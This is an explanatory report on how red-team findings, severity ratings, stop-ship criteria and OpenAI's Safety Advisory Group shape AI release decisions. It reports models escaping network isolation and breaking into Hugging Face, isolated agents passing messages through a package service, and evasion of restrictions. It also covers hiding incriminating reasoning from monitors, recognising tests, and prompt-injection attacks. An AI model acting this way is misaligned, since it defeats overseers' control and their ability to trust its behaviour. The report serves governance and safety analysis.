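# How severe red-team findings reach, delay or fail to stop AI releases

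## From a red-team finding to a release decision

AI developers test their models before release, partly by deliberately attacking them, which the industry calls red teaming. Testers try to get dangerous instructions out of a model, make it leak private data, push it past its permissions or have it imitate a real person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Engineers repair much of what testers find. Some findings are bad enough to put a launch in doubt, and then somebody has to weigh the problem against the launch date. That choice depends on who hears about the finding, what authority they have to act, how the finding is described to them and how close the launch is when they hear.

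### The vocabulary

A red-team finding is a recorded failure that testers produced by attacking or stressing a model or product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's AI Red Team describes an attack in five parts: the system under test, the actor the tester is playing, the procedure, the weakness that let the attack work, and the impact. The actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user who triggers the failure by accident.

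Severity is the size of the harm if the failure happened to real people. It is one half of risk, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A failure can be severe and rare at once, and it is easy to answer a question about how bad it is by saying how seldom it happens. A critical finding is one whose severity rating obliges someone above the product team to decide whether release can go ahead. (OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also uses "Critical" for its highest level of dangerous ability in a model, which is a different thing.)

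A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others sit around the model, such as a classifier, a second program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. OpenAI combined both kinds with offline detection of abuse when preparing GPT-6 Astra for release in September 2026. Residual risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards are working.

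For much of a test period, testers attack earlier snapshots of a model (copies saved during its development) rather than the version that will ship. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024 and saw a series of snapshots with safeguards at different stages of readiness.

External release gives customers or the public access to a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a working system available only inside the organisation that built it. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. So staff can be using a model on company code before anyone has decided whether to release it to the public.

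A system card is a developer's report, published at release, on a model's tests, safeguards and known limits. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for and managing severe risks. It usually consists of if-then commitments, which require the developer to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. These policies set a high bar for "severe". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for meeting Californian and EU law, sets it at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Many failures that would alarm a product team, including the one below, fall far short of that.

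### One finding, step by step

The following case is invented. A company plans to launch a voice assistant in three weeks. A tester plays it forty seconds of a radio presenter speaking and asks it to continue in the same voice. After several attempts, the assistant reads out a plea for money in a voice that sounds like the presenter's.

The tester writes this up with the clip, the exact request, the snapshot, the settings and the resulting audio so that a colleague can try it again. If the finding had come from outside the company, it might already have been lost. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. Many researchers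 did not know where to send a report, because a developer may have two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

An engineer on the safety team then tries to reproduce the failure and records how often it recurs. Suppose the imitation comes back in 3 of 200 tries, a rate of 1.5%. An engineer who stopped after ten tries would have had an 86% chance of never seeing it, and "could not reproduce" is an accepted reason to close a ticket.

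Next a reviewer rates the severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a four-level scale from the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Failures at the top two levels must go to a human, marginal ones get periodic sampling, and software handles the negligible ones. That scale is for monitoring AI agents at work, but a pre-release scale serves much the same purpose. The boundary between critical and marginal is important because senior people stop hearing about findings rated below it. A finding can cross that boundary without anyone lying, because "imitates real people on request" and "occasional drift from the default voice" can describe the same recording.

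The finding now needs an owner, meaning a named person with a due date in the tracking system. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues write, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This makes sense because the product team knows the product, but that team also has a launch to deliver. In the invented company, the voice team blames the underlying model, the model team blames the voice team's settings, and four days pass. Ranking can also delay a fix. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company prioritises its responses to test results by impact, feasibility and alignment with its risk thresholds. Under a rule like that, a severe finding that is hard to fix could rank below a less severe one that takes an afternoon to fix.

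Because the reviewer rated the imitation critical, the head of safety escalates the finding, which means sending it to a person or group with more authority over the release. Here, that is the group that prepares the launch decision. Six pages and an audio file become a paragraph in a memo, then a yellow cell in a table of launch risks. An executive who sees only the cell cannot tell how good the imitation was. Companies also do not always write down how findings should be escalated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for its escalation procedures in case of incidents, because the developer promised in its framework only that senior decision-makers would be involved throughout.

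Meanwhile, the owner prepares a response. More training might remove the behaviour from the model. Alternatively, the company could leave the weakness in the model and guard against it by limiting the assistant to preset voices and adding a classifier that ends the conversation when the voice changes. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-4o after testing found rare cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and acknowledged that the weakness remained. At this stage, a planned safeguard can be mistakenly reported as finished, as when an engineer's "we are adding a classifier" becomes "there is a classifier" in the memo.

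The testers then attack again, ideally with new clips, using the version that will ship with its safeguards on, and record the results. A deadline shortens this step the most because the earlier steps have already used some of the available time. In this example, the classifier is ready on a Thursday and the launch is on Monday, so the testers have one working day.

In our invented example, an executive makes the go/no-go decision on Friday afternoon, choosing whether to release, delay, restrict or cancel. A good record names the executive, the evidence and the residual risk he or she agreed to carry. Agreeing to carry that risk is called risk acceptance. For models under its governance framework, OpenAI documents why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If the retest report arrives on Friday evening, the executive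 has already decided without it.

### Severity, hearing and stopping

Arguments about a disputed release often confuse three questions: how bad the failure was, whether the decider knew about it, and whether anyone could have stopped the release because of it. The answer to one is little help in answering the others. The tester may have rated the imitation catastrophic in a tracker that no executive opens. The executive may have listened to the recording and launched anyway, without breaking any rules. A safety lead may have a veto, the power to stop a release without anyone else's agreement, but be unable to use it on a finding that a reviewer has already downgraded to marginal.

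Under OpenAI's published process, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees that decision. Leadership can therefore reject the group's advice even when the group is fully informed about the red-team findings.

The range of risks a body reviews also matters. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the July 2026 launch of two new voice models, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the group concluded that neither model could plausibly reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement without handing work to other models. Testers had also tried to make the models impersonate people, but impersonation is not one of those three categories. The group's review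 therefore leaves open who would have ruled on a convincing imitation of a radio presenter.

A company can link a finding's severity to the decision to stop a release by setting up a release gate, a point that a product passes only if stated conditions hold or an authorised person waives them. The most direct such condition is a stop-ship criterion, a written rule set in advance for what halts a release. Someone still has to report the finding at its true severity.

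### What can happen to the release

NIST advises developers to evaluate the costs of failure regularly to inform go/no-go decisions. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, asked the obvious follow-up, which is how much cost is too much, and found no figure in the guidance. The decider has more to choose from than go and no-go:

- Release as planned, with the failure unrepaired or partly repaired. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card full of remaining failures, the Federation of American Scientists noted, one of them a program to calculate attractiveness from gender and race.
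- Release with safeguards. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and still went out, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and monitoring of its tool use, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) sets out.
- Restricted release, to fewer people or with functions missing. The invented assistant could launch without accepting audio clips. In a staged release the developer widens access group by group, with checks in between.
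- Delay, with or without a new date. This can begin long before a launch: OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
- Cancellation, of the whole model or of the one feature.
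- Withdrawal after release. A developer can switch off a service that runs on its own computers. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, or a fake recording already in circulation.

Some companies list fewer of these options in writing. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a leadership team may ask for more testing, require more mitigations or approve the model. The list doesn't include refusing approval outright, although the same developer promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and no mitigation works.

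### Why AI findings are harder to close than ordinary bugs

Software teams have long practice at sorting bugs. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the research, covers ranking by severity, urgency and cost, tools that estimate how severe a bug is, and methods that assign bugs to developers according to workload and the dependencies between bugs. It helps that an ordinary bug usually has an address. An engineer changes the faulty lines, the test that failed now passes, and it passes again tomorrow. (Some ordinary bugs are intermittent, and engineers hate them for it.)

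A model may fail on only a fraction of tries, so a short run of clean tests is weak evidence that a repair worked. In the invented case, the failure rate was 1.5%. If each try is independent, a model with no repair at all would still get through 50 attempts without an imitation 47% of the time, since 0.985 to the power of 50 is about 0.47. Testers would need about 200 clean tries to bring that chance down to 5%, and about 30,000 to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence. An attacker who repeats the original request 100 times has a 78% chance of at least one success. Scores from larger test sets also vary by chance. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 0.88, and OpenAI reported that the drop was not statistically significant. Even if that is right, the model may have gotten worse.

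A repair may also work only on the attack that prompted it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a model tested at Microsoft usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared as writing on an image. Similarly, the voice assistant trained to refuse "carry on in this voice" may still comply with "read it the way she would", or with the same request in Portuguese. OpenAI cautions that strong results on its artificially generated voice prompts "may not translate to production behavior", where conversations run longer and users persist. Safeguards can also block too much. The GPT-4o voice classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests, but OpenAI warned that it might cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English, and dropped conversations give a product team a reason to loosen the classifier.

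Meanwhile, developers keep training the model, partly to repair other findings, and a later round of training can bring back a failure that an earlier one removed. OpenAI told the G7 that risk scores may need ongoing validation for this reason. It also retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, from earlier test periods. Kwon and Casper argue that systems in internal use may change even faster, because no release schedule forces the developer to settle on a version. Closing a finding therefore applies only to one snapshot of the model with one set of safeguards, and the last repairs before a launch create the version that testers have had the least time to attack. To test that version of GPT-4o, OpenAI reserved a fourth phase of outside testing, in which 65 testers tried the final candidates in the iPhone app.

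## Stop-ship criteria: findings that should halt a release

A stop-ship criterion is a condition, written down before anyone knows the test results, that halts a release if testers find it is met. It must describe an observation that two reviewers would record the same way and state that the release stops unless an authorised person lifts the stop. For the invented voice assistant, a criterion might be: "If the release candidate imitates a real person's voice in any of 3,000 scripted attempts, we do not launch until the head of safety signs a waiver."

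Stop-ship criteria differ from severity labels, targets and guidelines, which don't require a company to halt a release. A severity label only ranks a finding. Microsoft, for example, publishes a severity classification for Windows that its security response staff use to sort bug reports. A critical rating for a voice-imitation finding gets a senior person's attention, but that person may launch the product anyway. A team that misses a target, such as "imitations below one in 1,000 by spring", can explain why and ship. A guideline, such as "avoid products that can impersonate people", leaves readers to decide what counts as impersonation and what to do about it. If managers have waived a stop-ship criterion four times running, the product team will reasonably treat it as a target.

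### Software: the bug bar and the final review

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), its process for building secure software, uses a "bug bar" to set in advance how severe each type of vulnerability is and which ones a team must fix before release. In Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, the Critical rating for servers covers network worms, which spread between machines by themselves, and unavoidable cases where an attacker takes over the server. Important covers attacks that need a non-default setup or that an existing protection can help prevent. Reviewers can also lower certain Critical server bugs to Important when the attack depends on a user doing something. People can still disagree about a bug, but instead of debating whether it is bad enough to delay the product, they can ask a narrower question, such as whether opening an email counts as user interaction, which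 an engineer with no stake in the launch date can answer.

Microsoft's current guidance, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, recommends setting the security bar early and "never relaxing it once it's been set". Near the end of a project, the central security team carries out a Final Security Review, which a product must complete before shipping, according to O'Reilly's *Stage 9*, a chapter from a book on the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

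Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 text that the company offers as an illustration of the process, advises teams to schedule the review four to six weeks before release, because it can take from a few days to six weeks and may force changes to the code. A security advisor goes through the threat models, the results of automated tools and every security issue that the team deferred or rejected. Checking the deferred and rejected issues is probably the most useful step, because deferral is the easiest way to shorten a bug list. On paper, no release can pass with a known vulnerability rated Critical, Important, Moderate or even Low.

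Few products would ship on those terms, and the text provides ways around them. If the team cannot meet a requirement but the advisor finds the overall risk tolerable, the project passes with exceptions, which the team must log and correct in the next release. If the advisor and the team cannot agree, the advisor cannot approve the project and it cannot ship. The team then corrects what it can or escalates to higher management. To escalate, both sides write a single report describing the risk and the reason for escalating, which normally goes to the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. A joint report is a good idea because neither side controls the wording alone. Those executives can overrule the advisor and allow the release.

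Under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), some conduct means immediate failure, such as claiming, contrary to the evidence, that a product passed its review or that the SDL does not apply to it.

Under the newer guidance, an exception includes a written reason, short-term protective measures, a repair plan and an expiry date. The severity of the risk determines which level of management must approve it. If the exception expires before the repair is done, the team must seek approval again. This is stricter than the 2012 deadline of "the next release", which can be postponed.

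### Spaceflight and airlines

Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must hold for a rocket's countdown to continue. Weather rules are the most familiar, and NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* lists the conditions for moving the mission's rocket to the pad and for launching it. With such a list, nobody in the control room has to weigh the wind against the schedule.

The countdown comes after a series of release gates. Under one NASA directive, the agency's launch manager chairs a flight readiness review about three days before launch. A launch readiness review follows no later than the day before launch and closes any actions still open from the first review. Officials then sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness, and a final poll before liftoff gives the team one last chance to stop the launch.

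Staff can ask for relief from a NASA requirement, documented as a waiver or a deviation, but they must comply until someone formally grants it. NASA's *NPR 8715.3E*, the agency's general safety rules, calls such requests "an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". NASA (2021) delegates the authority to approve relief from its mission safety requirements. According to an older document, NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a team could attach several requests to one waiver early in a project, but after a set decision point each request had to go to the appropriate authority separately, which makes it harder to hide a serious late exception among trivial ones.

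The first flight of NASA's Space Launch System, Artemis I in 2022, shows how far a limit can be extended. The rocket carried a flight termination system, which destroys it if it flies out of control. The US Space Force unit that runs the launch range required NASA to test that system and launch within 20 days of the test. In August the range extended the limit to 25 days, SpaceNews reported. The 25 days ran out on 6 September with the rocket still on the ground. To try again, NASA had to fix a hydrogen leak, pass a fuelling test and obtain a waiver, according to *NASA targets Sept. 23 for next Artemis 1 launch attempt*. *Range gives NASA waiver to launch SLS on September 27th* (2022), a somewhat disapproving account in Behind the Black, reports that the range then allowed a launch as late as 2 October. By these dates, that was about 51 days after the test.

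Whether that was sound engineering or an erosion of standards depends on what the range knew about the batteries. The waiver came from outside the organisation that wanted to launch, and it had an end date.

Airlines settle most exceptions before a fault occurs. Under US rules, a crew may not take off with broken equipment unless the airline's minimum equipment list, which the Federal Aviation Administration approves in advance, permits flight without that item. Many entries come with conditions and a repair deadline, often three or ten days. Staff record the defect where the pilots can see it, and the captain can still refuse the aircraft. If the list does not cover the fault, the airline can ask the agency for a special permit to fly the plane without passengers to a repair site.

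### What an AI model can do, and what it did wrong

AI developers also publish stop conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that these policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's mitigations are insufficient to manage the risks. Deciding whether mitigations are insufficient takes considerable judgement.

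Most of these policies start from a capability threshold, which concerns what a model could do, rather than a failure criterion, which concerns what it did wrong. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A model that does this when asked in a test has not malfunctioned, and OpenAI may want to keep the ability and sell it to defenders. Microsoft, by contrast, uses "Critical" for a defect that engineers want to remove.

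OpenAI measures ability with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, so the results are weak evidence of how the released version will behave. A model can cross a capability threshold and still ship, as GPT-6 Astra did, or fail badly without coming near one, as the invented voice assistant did.

At its High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At its Critical threshold, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is an odd condition for resuming development, because a company can specify a safeguard that it has not yet built.

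OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) grades misaligned behaviour by severity. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 means behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. OpenAI presents this as an improvement of about 53%, but a stop-ship criterion would need a fixed threshold for Astra that didn't depend on Sol's result.

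### Indicative thresholds and the benefit of the doubt

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated capability tests. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the group may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability. If the model exceeds one, the group can find that it has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. The finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Exceeding an indicative threshold therefore does not automatically halt a release.

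OpenAI partly makes up for this by acting before it is certain. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September, 25 days later. By then Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing, and OpenAI, worried that the test's answers had leaked into the training data, had built a new test from 20 recent vulnerabilities. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg notice, had earlier reported that the company was already planning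 as though new models could pose a High risk.

A stop-ship criterion can halt a release if the team shows that the model is dangerous, or halt it unless the team shows that it is not. These rules lead to different decisions whenever the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is shortly before a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applies the second rule, with a deadline, to training and testing rather than launches. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like this rule, a good stop-ship criterion needs a trigger, a deadline, and a default that takes effect if people cannot agree.

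People still have to act on such criteria. On 20 September an agent in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If this was a top-priority alert, the pause came about two hours late. The technical part can be quick, since OpenAI now has a control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

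### The blocking evaluation before internal use

OpenAI also evaluated Astra well before its public launch, through what it describes as "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Internal use had to wait until OpenAI had evaluated whether the model behaved as its developers intended. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before making it more widely available to its staff as a coding agent.

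Requiring a model to pass tests before staff use it makes sense because staff use is itself risky. 日本時事新聞 reports, in its account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before a model leaves isolation, some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction, and others replay past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

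The phrase leaves open whether a model must pass the evaluation or whether staff must merely complete it before they proceed. OpenAI gives no pass mark in its description of Astra's internal deployment, though its published results show that the choice of pass mark could change the outcome. After an automated reviewer had blocked an action, Astra never tried to get around the block, whereas Sol tried in 5% of runs. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or access error, Astra tried to get past it in 19% of runs, against 64% for Sol. Astra would have passed the first test and failed the second under a criterion of "no attempts to evade a restriction", but would have passed both under "better than the last model".

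### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of tries and each try is independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean tries in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean tries, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, 300 clean tries rule out failure rates above 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. The same formula gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 clean tries for one failure in 10,000 (29,956 without the approximation).

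A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a team that sees one failure in 30,000 tries cannot claim a rate below one in 10,000, even though its best estimate is one in 30,000. To make that claim, it would need about 47,000 tries in total with no second failure. If the team repairs the model instead, it has to start counting tries again from zero.

The replay of 54,218 coding tasks produced no severity-4 flag for Astra. By the same formula, the rate of such flags on similar tasks is probably below one in 18,000, which still allows up to about 55 flags per million tasks. In a separate test, the evaluator Apollo Research saw no falsified data labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false labels would do, so the rate under those conditions is probably below about one in 6,700.

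Both bounds are based only on detected failures. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the bound on the true rate doubles, from one in 18,000 to one in 9,000. This is a concern for Astra because the monitor in the coding replay judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

The formula doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because it assumes that the test tries are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive later. Attackers instead read each answer, change their approach and repeat whatever came closest to working. Thirty thousand rewordings of one trick may provide little more evidence than one try, and a trick that nobody tested may work every time.

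Even repeated attempts on a fixed set of attacks are hard to extrapolate from. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra would read while working. Averaged over scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%. If every attempt has the same chance of success in every scenario, about 0.6%, then the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 45%. But if the first attempt always succeeds in 8.5% of scenarios and no attempt ever succeeds in the rest, the chance would still be 8.5% after 100 attempts.

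A failure criterion for attacks should specify how much effort the attacker makes, not only how often attacks succeed. In one OpenAI test, an attacker that adapts to the model's replies gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. To turn this into a stop-ship criterion, a company would have to choose the attacker and the number of attempts before seeing the score.

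### Should a company tie its own hands?

The argument for fixing criteria in advance rests on three premises:

1. Close to a launch, pressure distorts people's judgement of a finding.
2. The company can state beforehand which findings should stop the release.
3. Those findings track real harm.

If all three hold, the company should write its criteria early and make them hard to change late. The main objection is that the worst failures are often unforeseen and so will match nothing on the list.

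Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from disasters, especially the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead after engineers had warned against it. Microsoft also assumes pressure in its procedures, observing in the 2012 text that a team seeking escalation typically has a business justification for not complying. But people close to a launch also know more than they did when they wrote the rules. An engineer who wants to relax a limit in the final week may be giving in to the schedule or may have better data, and Artemis I could be a case of either. The premise is sound enough to justify taking the decision away from the team with the deadline, but not to justify a rule that nobody can ever waive. If anything, unforeseen failures strengthen the premise, because a surprise in the final week leaves the most room for wishful thinking.

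The objection is strongest against the second premise. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had left messages in an internal service for managing software packages. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a criterion about that beforehand. OpenAI developed its test for similar conduct after the incident.

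A criterion could still have covered the harm without predicting the route. "No access to any system outside the test" would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, including the use of the package service. But people can argue about whether a case fits such broad wording. In simulated cyber challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra attacked targets outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. A manager facing a launch date could blame the 60 on unclear instructions, so a good criterion would specify beforehand which instructions count.

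As for the third premise, a fixed test can stop tracking harm. Its answers leak into training data, or developers train towards it until a good score means little. Models may also recognise the test. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses fixed tests for known risks and adds monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for failures beyond those risks.

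Such problems mostly undermine passing results. Failing a well-designed test usually reveals something about the model, but a model may pass because it recognised the test or never met the conditions that would make it fail. Similarly, the possibility of unforeseen failures is a strong reason not to release a model merely because it triggered no criterion, but it is no reason to ignore a criterion that the model did trigger. A company can accept the objection in full and still keep its list of criteria, as long as it does not treat triggering none of them as approval for release.

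Approval then has to rest on something else, possibly a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. If Astra's safety case had relied on agents being unable to communicate, messages in a package service would have invalidated it, even if no one had listed them as a failure. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an aspiration. But when a finding weakens a safety case, someone has to judge whether the argument still holds, and may have to do so shortly before a launch.

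## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: advice without a veto

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, but the chief executive, or a person the chief executive picks, decides whether to release it. OpenAI set up the group and a dedicated Preparedness team in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The detailed rules come from version 2, from April 2025, which is described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

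### The written route

Version 2 applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also applies to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only staff will use them, and to big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. When it is unclear whether a launch falls under the framework, the SAG decides. A launch needs no new review if an earlier Safeguards Report already addresses its risks, so the SAG may never review a new product built on an old model.

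OpenAI puts the results of its automated capability tests into a Capabilities Report, along with any observation that should change how the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) interprets them. The SAG uses this report to judge whether the model has reached High or Critical capability in any of the three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the launch could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each one. They include evidence of how well those safeguards work, an assessment of the residual risk and any notable gaps in the information. OpenAI says the report covers "planned safeguards", so the group may be reading about a classifier that is still unfinished.

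Most red-team findings that reach the SAG probably do so through the Safeguards Report. OpenAI lists expert red teaming as one way to check a safeguard, measured by how much success testers have with a given amount of resources. Suppose testers trick a model into explaining a difficult step in making a known pathogen. If the model has reached High capability in biology, the finding is evidence that its safeguards are too weak. If the model is below High, the framework doesn't require those safeguards, and the same finding has no obvious place in the review.

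The SAG weighs both reports against its threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and it may ask independent experts for an opinion. It then has three options:

1. It can find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and recommend release.
2. It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
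3. It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release.

None of these is an outright recommendation to cancel a release. When the group finds the safeguards insufficient, it is supposed to propose what would make them sufficient, and OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group could still propose conditions so strict that meeting them would take a year, but a member who thinks a model should never be released has to express that as a list of improvements.

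### What Appendix B allows

The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's Leadership, which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or a designated person. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to go ahead and whether to accept any residual risk. It also controls the resources for carrying out the framework, such as staff to build a missing safeguard.

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership may renew. OpenAI says the short terms keep perspectives fresh, which is reasonable, but they also mean that a member who opposes a launch depends on Leadership for a seat the following year. The appendix has no rule about removing a member mid-term. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

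The SAG also cannot block a decision by delaying it. Appendix B states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so leadership can decide without its participation. If the group asks for three more weeks of tests, the chief executive can wait for the results or launch without them.

The group's strongest powers come earlier in the process, when it approves the threat models and makes the "final determination" on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. These powers matter because the group makes no recommendation on a launch that escapes review. But they affect only what the group examines and don't allow it to block a launch.

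OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report if a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because new evidence changes how staff understand a model's safety. Meanwhile, the chair coordinates an immediate response with Leadership. OpenAI sets no deadline for this process. In the same version, it gave safety drills lower priority than continuous red teaming, so staff may get little practice with the fast track before they need it. Leadership can already act without the SAG, so an executive in a hurry to launch doesn't need the fast track.

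### When a rival releases first

OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust the level of protection it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are.

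The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds. If anyone can get step-by-step help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent fewer attacks than they otherwise would. But the clause uses the least careful developer as its benchmark. A company whose safeguards only have to be slightly stronger than those of a rival with none may have very few, and if other developers adopt the same clause, each can settle just above the worst. The main protection against this is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

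The public acknowledgement may also be easier to avoid than it looks. Even in an ordinary review, the SAG considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards suffice. A rival's careless release could therefore make the group more willing to accept the safeguards under review. OpenAI might not treat that as an adjustment, so it might not announce it.

### Findings that the route misses

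A risk belongs in a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. For this purpose, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far above the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in its Frontier Governance Framework.

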